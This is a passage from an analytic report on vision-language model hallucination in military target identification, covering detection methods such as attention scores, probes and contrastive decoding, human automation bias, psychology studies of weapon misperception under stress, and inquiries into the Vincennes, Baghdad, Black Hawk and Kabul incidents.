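The analyst would see a confidence of 88% for a sentence whose only important word was close to a coin toss.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, even the important token's probability can be uninformative. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested three reasoning models that rated emotions on a scale. With reasoning on, nearly all the probability went to a single rating, whereas with little or no reasoning it was more spread out. This is probably because the model has already chosen an answer in its reasoning, so the final token mostly repeats it. If the same happens with objects, a 99% probability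 for "rifle" would mean only that the word agrees with the preceding text.

### Reading the model's internals

Researchers have also looked for warning signs inside the network. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida developed the Prelim Attention Score (*PAS*, 2025), which measures how much the model relies on its own earlier words when it names an object.

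For each new token, the attention mechanism divides a total weight of 1 among the image, the question, a fixed start marker and the words the model has already written. PAS is the share that goes to the model's own words, averaged over the H attention heads in the network's first layer:

$$\text{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in \text{own earlier words}} A_h(k,j)$$

Here A is the weight that head h puts on word j when the model produces token k. If "rifle" draws 20% of its weight from the image, 10% from the question, 15% from the start marker and 55% from the model's own words, its PAS is 0.55. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination.

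The team tested PAS on three models from 2023, using long descriptions of everyday photographs. Its average AUROC, here the chance that an invented object scored higher than a real one, was 85.0%, compared with 62.2% for token probability and 80.3% for a measure of attention to the image. PAS needs no extra runs of the model, but it needs access to the attention weights, which users of closed models don't normally have.

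The score may partly measure an object's position in the description. As the text gets longer, a larger share of the model's attention goes to its own words, and invented objects may be more common near the end. That would explain why, in the first layer, low attention to the question or even to the start marker detected hallucinations almost as well. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would show whether position affects the score.

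PAS is also unsuited to short answers. If the model answers only "Rifle", there are no earlier words, so the score is zero whatever the image shows. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Seeing or guessing?* (2026) says scores closer to zero indicate a lower risk, and suggests remote sensing as a possible use. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave question answering and false attributes to future work, so PAS has not been shown to help check whether a man is armed or a tank is destroyed.

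Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucination before the model writes anything in *HALP*. The model processes the image and the question once, and a small separate network, called a probe, takes the resulting activations and returns a risk between 0 and 1. If the risk is high, software could crop the image or call a person before the analyst sees an answer such as "rifle".

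The team trained probes for eight open models on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, keeping a fifth for testing. Probes that read the activations at the end of the question had an AUROC of 90% to 93% for seven models and 61% for FastVLM-7B. Probes that read only the image encoder's output averaged 69%. Much of the signal therefore appeared after the model had combined the image with the question.

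These figures could overstate how well HALP detects a misread image. The benchmarks included mathematical diagrams, optical illusions and trick questions, and a probe could score well by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Training a probe on five benchmarks and testing it on the sixth would be harder, and closer to using it on drone footage for the first time.

### What abstention costs

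A system can use any of these scores to abstain, which means withholding an answer when the risk is too high. The threshold determines how many true reports the system withholds along with the false ones.

In the earlier base-rate example, 50 of 10,000 people were armed, and the system raised 344 alarms, 45 of them correct. Suppose a risk score separates the true alarms from the false ones with an AUROC of 85%, as PAS did for everyday objects, and that the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

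| False alarms withheld | False alarms left | True alarms left | Precision | Armed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 45 | 13% | 5 of 50 |
| 77% | 69 | 35 | 34% | 15 of 50 |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | 56% | 31 of 50 |

At the strictest threshold, the system misses most of the armed people, and nearly half of its alarms are still false. A patrol relying on it could walk into an ambush, and the people it wrongly flags remain in danger.

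The effect of withholding an answer depends on how the system handles it. If software records it as "no weapon", any weapon present is missed. If it goes to an analyst as "unclear", the analyst has to spend time on it but may still examine the person properly. A developer who reports only the accuracy of the answers given can hide both the misses and the extra work, so Huang argues for measuring accuracy and the share of questions answered separately.

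Conformal abstention sets the threshold more carefully, using examples with known answers to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Huang notes that this control depends on the setting in which the developer calibrated it.

### Subtracting a distorted image

Contrastive decoding tries to prevent the false word instead of flagging it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran a model on the original image v and on a copy v′ covered in random noise. As the noise increased on a picture of a black banana, the model leaned towards "yellow" and "green", the usual colours. They reasoned that subtracting the noisy prediction would remove this habit:

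$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v', x)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the logits, or token scores, x is the question and earlier words, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. NoLan, described earlier, makes the same subtraction but computes the subtracted scores without an image.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) also has a plausibility rule that excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised F1 by up to 7.4 points on POPE, the yes/no test of object presence.

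Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these gains do not come from reducing hallucination. VCD made LLaVA-1.5-7B output "yes" more often, which raises accuracy on a test where the model outputs "yes" too rarely. On POPE's random MSCOCO questions, the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from another image collection, where the model already output "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

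These accuracies understate the risk of false targets. Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, so the reported figures imply that VCD raised the false-positive rate from about 2% to 8% on the first set, even though it improved accuracy there, and from about 23% to 35% on the second.

Yin and colleagues matched the gains from contrastive decoding with sham methods. On the random MSCOCO questions, adding an instruction to answer "yes" where possible raised accuracy to 87.6%. Changing answers to "yes" when the choice was close raised it to 89.6%, a point above visual contrastive decoding (VCD).

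They also traced some of the gains to the plausibility rule. In one example, the model was asked about a mobile phone that wasn't there, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Drawing an answer at random from these probabilities would produce the wrong one 8.8% of the time. The rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers correctly, even without the contrast. Leng and colleagues had compared VCD with random drawing, so their measured gain from the contrast included this effect. The rule explains only part of VCD's gains, accounting for 1.6 of 2.8 points on one set of questions.

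The main follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026), extends the criticism. It examined 257 questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had wrongly answered "yes". Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes". Its adjustment separated false "yes" answers from true ones with an AUROC of 52.3%, which is close to guessing. Two related methods were somewhat more selective, at 63.9% and 69.1%, but still did not reliably correct the errors.

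The team also measured the share of free descriptions that contained an invented object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw each token at random by probability | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| The same, with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Always take the most probable token | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Always taking the most probable token worked better than VCD on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment for LLaVA with random numbers of similar size, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

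*First Logit Boosting* (2026) still accepts the original explanation that contrastive decoding suppresses language priors. Its main objections are that the method needs two runs per token and loses its effect over long answers. Neither critique tested NoLan, but NoLan's rise in false positives on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits the same pattern. An army choosing a decoding method should ask how its false-positive rate compares with that of always taking the most probable token.

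### Checks that require a located object

A separate detector can test a claim that an object is present by searching the image for it. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a detector four phrasings of the claim. For a rifle, these would be "rifle", "a photo of rifle", "an image containing rifle" and "rifle in the scene". If the rifle is in the image, all four should produce strong matches in the same place.

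The method scores the strength of the matches and how well the boxes agree, then takes the geometric mean of the two scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so strong matches scattered around the picture are not enough for a high score. In free descriptions, the method removes objects that score too low.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions containing an invented object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%, a much larger drop than contrastive decoding achieved. But this measure doesn't penalise a filter for deleting real objects. Accuracy on adversarial POPE questions, which does count missed objects, rose by only 3.2 points.

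This check is best suited to wholly invented objects, such as a launcher reported in an empty courtyard, and is weaker against misclassification. If the detector mistakes a tripod for a rifle, all four wordings may produce the same box around the tripod, and their agreement will make the mistake look better supported. The four answers come from one detector and one image, so they can share an error, just as two checkers can. The check also doesn't cover attributes, such as whether a tank works, though the box shows the analyst where to look.

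### When a person checks

Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the system. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most.

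The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so trained analysts might behave differently. The result is still a reason for concern that short training courses might give analysts just enough familiarity to trust a system too much. The experiment can't show that training would have this effect, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge.

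Newer research on language models has similar findings. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (March 2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people using these models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its own users for such effects. A former senior military official told the outlet that demand for new targets grows as a conflict goes on, which would leave less time to check each one.

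OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* describes a lockdown that began when a gun detector mistook a pupil's clarinet for a gun. A gun detector's false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025 shows that a human check can catch an error and still not protect anyone from its consequences.

A school's detection system, made by Omnilert, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm, according to a CNN report in AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). The district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal didn't immediately realise that the alert had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local police. By the account of the student, Taki Allen, about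 eight police cars arrived, and officers pointed a gun at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found nothing.

These accounts do not show that the detector was a VLM. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* lists the detector's task as recognition or object detection. The detector misclassified a real packet, so the case is evidence about alarms and human review, not about invented objects.

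Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", with rapid human verification. That is fair as a description of the review, since the reviewers looked at the evidence and reached the right answer. But the cancellation did not reach everyone who had received the alarm, and the police acted on the alarm. Likewise, if an analyst corrects a VLM's report of an armed man, the correction has to reach everyone who received the report before any of them acts on it.

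## How people misperceive weapons and targets under stress

The people who check a model's reports can also mistake a harmless object for a weapon. A soldier who glimpses a man on the road with a tripod might take it for a rifle because the soldier can't tell the two objects apart at that distance, or because the soldier can tell them apart fairly well but calls anything doubtful a rifle. Psychologists have measured these two weaknesses separately, and stress affects them differently.

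### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, quantifies each weakness. It assumes that every object resembles a gun to some degree in the observer's eyes, and that this impression varies with light, angle and attention. The strengths of the impressions made by guns and by harmless objects therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The observer says "armed" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

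Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the hit rate H, the share of armed people the observer calls armed, and the false-alarm rate F, which is another name for the false-positive rate:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

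The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a soldier correctly calls 85 of 100 armed people armed and wrongly calls 20 of 100 unarmed people armed. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.88 and c is −0.10. A negative c means the soldier leans towards "armed". The table shows two ways stress could raise the soldier's false alarms from 20 to 35.

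| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.88 | −0.10 |
| Only the criterion shifts | 0.93 | 0.35 | 1.88 | −0.55 |
| Only sensitivity falls | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.97 | −0.10 |

Unarmed people are in equal danger in both stressed conditions, which differ only in hit rate. If the criterion has shifted, the soldier can return to 20 false alarms by requiring more evidence, but will then miss 15 armed people instead of 7. If sensitivity has fallen, requiring more evidence means missing many more armed people, and only a better view or more time will help.

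### Guns, tools and a half-second deadline

In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Keith Payne showed participants a photograph of a Black or White face and then a gun or hand tool, each for a fifth of a second. They had to ignore the face and identify the object. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* reports that they identified guns faster, and tools more slowly, after a Black face than after a White one. When Payne made people answer within half a second, the bias appeared in their errors instead of their speed, and they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

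Payne used a method called process dissociation to find out what the deadline had changed. It assumes that a person identifies the object properly with probability C and, when that fails, follows an automatic association and answers "gun" with probability A. The two rates are then

$$H = C + A(1-C) \qquad\qquad F = A(1-C)$$

so C is simply H − F. For the calm soldier in the example, C is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 and A is 0.20/0.35 = 0.57.

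Payne found that the face changed only A and the deadline lowered only C. In signal-detection terms, this roughly means that the face shifted the criterion and the deadline reduced sensitivity. Haste can therefore make a prejudice more dangerous without making it stronger. If the soldier's C falls from 0.65 to 0.40 while A stays at 0.57, the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 34%, because the soldier relies on the association more often.

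### The shooter task

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) had players decide whether to shoot instead of naming an object. *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* describes a version in which one to four empty street scenes appear briefly, followed by a Black or White man. He is holding a pistol, a revolver, a drink can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. The player presses one key to shoot and another to hold fire.

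The results depended on the time allowed, as in Payne's work. With 850 milliseconds to respond, players were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to spare unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, according to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*. With 630 milliseconds, they were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black. Correll and colleagues found that race shifted the criterion (the threshold for deciding to shoot) and left sensitivity (the ability to tell armed men from unarmed men) about the same.

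The game's scoring favored a low criterion. A player won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. Players therefore score best by shooting whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three. If half the men are armed, a player with a d′ of 1.88 would score best with a c of −0.37, and would shoot 28% of the unarmed men. Some of the readiness to shoot was therefore a sensible response to the rules. But the rules were the same for Black and White targets, so they can't explain the difference in how players responded to them.

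In a meta-analysis of 42 studies, Mekawi and Bresin (2015) found that participants were slightly quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed White ones, and slightly slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets. Participants also had a somewhat lower threshold for shooting Black targets. Each effect was small, between about 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

Other cues to danger can have a similar effect. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes an experiment in which US military cadets responded faster and more accurately to armed men in traditional Arab dress than to other armed men. They were also more likely to mistake harmless objects for guns when men in that dress held them. A lower criterion produces this combination of more hits and more false alarms. Looking only at the cadets' performance with armed men would have suggested that the cue helped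 them.

Researchers disagree about what a shift in the cut-off, c, means. The soldier may see something that looks like a tripod and still decide to call it a rifle, or the tripod may actually look more like a rifle to someone who expects one. Signal detection theory can't distinguish these explanations, because lowering the cut-off gives the same hit and false-alarm rates as moving both bell curves up by the same amount. *Priors and prejudice* favours the second explanation, that expectation changes perception. *How race affects evidence accumulation* models a decision as evidence that builds up to a threshold, uses response times as well as errors, and also finds an effect of race on the evidence. If these papers are right, telling soldiers to be more careful would help less than changing what they expect to see.

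### Police officers and the fear of being shot

In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues found that police officers were faster and more accurate on the shooter task than members of the community. Both groups shot armed Black targets more quickly than armed white ones, but only the community members set a lower criterion for shooting Black targets. Training may therefore improve the final decision without changing the first impulse.

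Later results with officers vary. James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 patrol officers with lifelike videos and found the reverse of the usual bias. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White suspects, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White suspects. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* compared about 440 police officers and civilians and found a bias in the usual direction, this time against Arab targets. Participants responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed man was Arab than when he was White.

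The rate of mistaken shootings varies even more than the bias. Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, tested 52 German police cadets with video scenarios on an indoor firing range and recorded no shootings of unarmed people. The shooter task, by contrast, produces many errors because its designers chose a deadline short enough to cause them, so its error rates should not be applied to patrols.

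A false-alarm rate (F) of zero also doesn't prove that an officer never errs. It would make z(F) infinite, so researchers replace the zero with a small number before calculating d′. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* uses 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of trials with a harmless object. An officer with no false alarms in 25 such trials would be assigned a rate of 3.8%.

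None of these tasks put the participants in danger. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) came closer by testing 36 police officers with a small cannon that could fire plastic bullets at them in the high-anxiety condition. Suspects appeared suddenly on a screen and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In the high-anxiety condition, officers shot surrendering suspects more often, fired faster at armed ones, and hit their targets less often. Their gaze did not measurably change, so the team concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected and less on what they saw.

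Nieuwenhuys and colleagues describe this as a bias towards shooting, which is a shift in criterion. Their experiment is the best evidence here that fear and haste have different effects, but it doesn't fully separate them because fear also made the officers hurry. The officers' unchanged gaze doesn't rule out a loss of perception, because a frightened person can look straight at a wallet and take in less of it.

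Officers have a practical reason to act on expectation. *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, a paper on training police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground needed 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to fire back, so an officer who waits to see the gun move will often be too late. But danger doesn't lead every officer to shoot on expectation. The paper also cites a study of Norwegian officers, who tended in real confrontations to hold their fire until a threat became an actual attack.

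Evidence on how the body's stress response affects perception is limited. *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* timed the pictures in a shooter task to different phases of the heartbeat and found that the phase changed the racial pattern of errors. The result needs repeating because the study had 30 participants and the p-value was 0.027. In *Queues, crowds, and angry mobs*, 90 people matched faces in a virtual airport, and an agitated crowd had no detectable effect on their sensitivity or criterion. However, the virtual crowd posed no real threat to participants, and a study with 30 people per group could easily miss a modest effect.

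Where officers look may matter more than how calm they feel. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and found that accurate decisions are associated with looking at the right things, above all the suspect's hands. In one of them, by Vickers and Lewinski (2012), elite officers who correctly shot an armed man had increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18% to 71%. When the man pulled out a phone instead, 8 of 13 rookies made the wrong decision, compared with 2 of 11 elite officers. The groups are tiny, but the difference is large, and instructors can teach officers where to look.

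### What four inquiries can add

Real attacks involve more fear, more people and more equipment than any of these experiments. Official inquiries reconstruct them in detail and can show where a false belief came from and why nobody corrected it. They can't be used to calculate d′ or c, because they don't cover the hundreds of people whom soldiers correctly left alone. The table begins with the case involving the most acute pressure and ends with the one involving the longest observation.

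| Case | What was there | What the crew expected | What they reported | The check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing airliner sending a civilian code | An Iranian air attack | A descending F-14 fighter | The air-defence officer didn't read the altitude on his own console |
| Baghdad, 2007 | A photographer with a long lens, near other men | Fighters attacking US troops | A man with a rocket launcher | A request for permission to fire did not expose the error |
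| Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994 | Two US helicopters with external fuel tanks | No friendly aircraft in the area | Two Iraqi attack helicopters | The second pilot did not say that he was unsure |
| Kabul, 2021 | An aid worker in a white car, and children | A car bomb | A car carrying fighters and explosives | Nobody overturned the first interpretation or noticed a child in time |

### USS Vincennes and "scenario fulfilment"

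On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

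The crew couldn't see the aircraft and depended on radar and radio signals. The tapes showed it climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. But the sailor responsible for identification had picked up a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment trained on the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away, so the signal could have come from a military plane on the ground. His first mistake was to attribute a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

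The second error is harder to explain. As the airliner came within about 15 miles, the petty officer who passed on tactical information began to report that it was losing height. It was above 11,000 feet and still climbing, as his own console would have shown. One crew member later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty worked out that the airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

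The tapes differed so much from the crew's memories that Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the petty officer had distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which the investigation termed scenario fulfilment. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, commanders had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier.

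The diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have called out the aircraft's range, which really was falling, and his listeners may have heard it as altitude. Or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his screen. Expectation would still help explain why nobody questioned him.

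Several people could have done so. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". The senior officers' shared large screens could not display altitude. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they had worked this out for themselves. If they got it from the petty officer, the four reports amounted to one piece of evidence, as matching outputs from two systems with shared errors would.

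Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was heading for the ship, was not answering warnings, and would have been considered a possible threat anyway. The error persisted after the attack, when Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted him.

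### Baghdad: a lens beside real weapons

On 12 July 2007, US attack helicopters came to help troops under fire in eastern Baghdad. A Reuters photographer leaned round a wall to photograph a US vehicle about 100 metres away. According to *CENTCOM Releases Report on Apache Gun Camera Video From Iraq* (2010), the pilots mistook his lens for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. Helicopter fire killed him and a colleague and wounded two children.

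The US Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) includes stills from the gun camera. Investigators labelled the first "possible cameras with telephoto lens". In a still from half a minute later, they labelled a rifle and a grenade launcher in other men's hands. A still from 27 seconds after that shows the photographer at the corner with what they labelled a "probable telephoto lens". The file also includes photographs that soldiers took of a rifle, a grenade launcher and a Canon camera when they searched the scene.

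If those labels are right, the crew's expectation was partly sound, which made it harder to resist. When some men in a group carry weapons, a long dark tube in another man's hands is more likely to be a weapon. The crew's mistake was to treat the group's weapons as proof of what this man was holding, much like the models' errors on the patterned grids. But the investigators labelled still frames after they had recovered the camera, while the pilots had only a few seconds to judge a moving picture, so the labels are weak evidence of what the pilots could have recognised at the time.

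NewsOne reports that in the video of the attack, the crew asks for permission to fire. Whoever receives such a request can compare the crew's description with the rules, but can't tell that the description is false without also seeing the picture or knowing something that contradicts it. The Army's investigator recommended that commanders tell units when journalists were working in their area, and encourage or require the journalists to wear identifying vests. Knowing that journalists were nearby would have given the crew another explanation for a long tube, and a vest would have made the photographer look different. The investigation found that the crews had acted within the laws of war and their rules of engagement, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

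### Two Black Hawks and a few seconds' look

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. GAO, which conducts investigations for the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's inquiry and questioned both pilots for its report *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

The fighters were supposed to be the first aircraft into the area each day, so the pilots did not expect to meet friendly ones. The day's flight schedule listed the helicopters' times only as "as required". The lead pilot flew past once and looked at the helicopters for 3 to 4 seconds. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, but assumed that they were Iraqi Hind attack helicopters because they were in the middle of Iraq. A Hind carries weapons on stubby wings, and these Black Hawks had fuel tanks in a similar place. According to The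 National Interest's *Tragedy*, the pilot first called out "Hind", then "Hip", a different Soviet-built type, and then "Hind" again, so his final report did not show his earlier doubt.

The second pilot was farther away and looked for 2 to 3 seconds. When the lead pilot asked him to confirm, he answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The Air Force inquiry concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably take the reply as agreement that they were Hinds. It therefore counted as a second identification, although the second pilot had not identified the helicopters.

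Other safeguards failed. The fighters' electronic identification queries to the helicopters got no usable reply, and investigators never established why. A US radar plane was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters, and its crew knew that Black Hawks had entered the area, but they did not tell the fighter pilots. The pilots had orders to report any unidentified aircraft to a commander on that plane, who had the authority to stop them, but they did not contact him.

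A brief look from a fast aircraft lowers sensitivity, as a deadline does in the laboratory, but these pilots set their own deadline. The helicopters were slow and threatened nobody, and the official directing that day's mission told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters left the zone. The second pilot told GAO, "We should have taken another pass." The lead pilot had some reason for stress, since he was worried about ground fire and flying into the ground. The commander of the operation suspected another motive, because rival F-16 pilots were due 10 to 15 minutes later and the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance of a kill if they had reported the contact.

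### Kabul: eight hours of watching

The Kabul strike shows that people can misperceive a target even when they aren't rushed. On 29 August 2021, US forces watched a white Toyota Corolla from the air for eight hours before a drone fired on it. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that the operators believed the car carried Islamic State fighters and explosives. Its driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

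Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed about 170 civilians and 13 US troops at Kabul airport. The US military was expecting another attack, so ordinary errands could look like preparations for one. The military thought containers Ahmadi had loaded into the car were explosives, but The New York Times later concluded that they held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official review. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him as blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It overlaps with scenario fulfilment, but the errors in the two cases differed. The Vincennes petty officer reported numbers that contradicted his screen, while analysts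 in the Kabul case could describe each event accurately and still misinterpret it.

Long observation doesn't correct this, because each misread event adds to the analyst's confidence. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a driver is an attacker, then sees eight events, such as a stop at a building or the loading of a container. Each is as likely for an aid worker as for an attacker, so the events are no evidence either way and the odds should stay at 1 to 100. But if the analyst treats every event as twice as likely for an attacker, the odds double eight times and reach 256 to 100, a probability of 72%. After another eight such events, they would be about 655 to 1.

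Said also described the strike as unique, carried out with little time and under high threat, and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The lack of time and the high threat could both have played a part. The final decision may well have been hurried, and the team missed a child who appeared on the video shortly before the launch. But their belief that the car was a bomb came from hours of surveillance, and being calmer in the last few minutes would not have corrected it. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't trace which observation first led the team to the wrong car.

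The two causes need different remedies. More time, a second pass or practice in looking at the hands can help someone who is rushed or frightened, but someone who has settled on a false explanation will use the extra time to collect more support for it. The NZ Herald reports that Said recommended new measures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One measure against the bias would be to show the footage to an analyst who doesn't know what the others suspect, and to ask "What is he loading?" before anyone mentions a bomb. A neutral question is safer with a model for the same reason.

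## Whether a model's fabrication is comparable to a soldier's mistake

Soldiers also report weapons that aren't there, and no army responds by taking soldiers out of target identification. A developer could use this fact to defend a vision-language model with a high error rate. Set out in steps, the defence is:

1. Models and soldiers both make these errors when expectation outweighs evidence.
2. Errors with the same cause are the same kind of error.
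3. Models err no more often than soldiers under stress.
4. So hallucination is no special reason to keep models out of target identification.

### How far the causes are alike

Experiments on hearing provide some of the clearest evidence that expectation can make people report something absent. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, asked 59 people to listen for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. Early on, the checkerboard usually came with a tone that people could just hear. Later there was often no tone, but people still sometimes reported one. This happened in all four groups, including people who had no psychiatric diagnosis and did not hear voices. People who heard voices every day reported absent tones more often and with more confidence.

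Powers and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian account of perception, in which the brain combines an expectation, or prior, with the evidence of the senses. A number written ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how much weight a person gives to the prior. In simplified form,

$$\text{belief} = \frac{\nu \times \text{expectation} + \text{evidence}}{\nu + 1}$$

Suppose the checkerboard leads a listener to expect a tone with 80% probability, while the sound alone suggests 10%. If ν is 1, the two count equally and the belief is 45%, so the listener would probably answer "no". If ν is 3, the belief is 62.5% and the answer would probably be "yes". When the team fitted a fuller model to people's answers, ν was higher among those who heard voices, whether or not they had a diagnosis.

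A language prior can override an image in a similar way, so the developer is right that expectation can outweigh evidence in both people and models.

In the study by Powers and colleagues, expectation seems to have changed what participants heard as well as what they answered. Brain areas that respond to real tones were more active when participants reported hearing a tone that had not been played than when they correctly reported none. Words cannot have this effect on the image encoder of a standard vision-language model, because the encoder finishes before the language model starts. The model can therefore still hold accurate information about the image when it writes a false description.

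In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) gave 131 people and five models the same drawing, in which a short slanted line points at the top dot in a column of 11. When asked which dot the line would hit if extended, people gave answers that averaged between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and all five models erred in the same direction. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a simple probe could read the correct dot from the encoder's output to within about 0.7 of a dot, although the model's answers were off by more than four. Partway through the language model, the most likely answer was "1", which is correct, but later layers replaced it with "5". A model might favour "1" at that stage for reasons unrelated to the line, so the test needs repeating with a correct dot in the middle of the column,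 as Watanabe and colleagues recommend.

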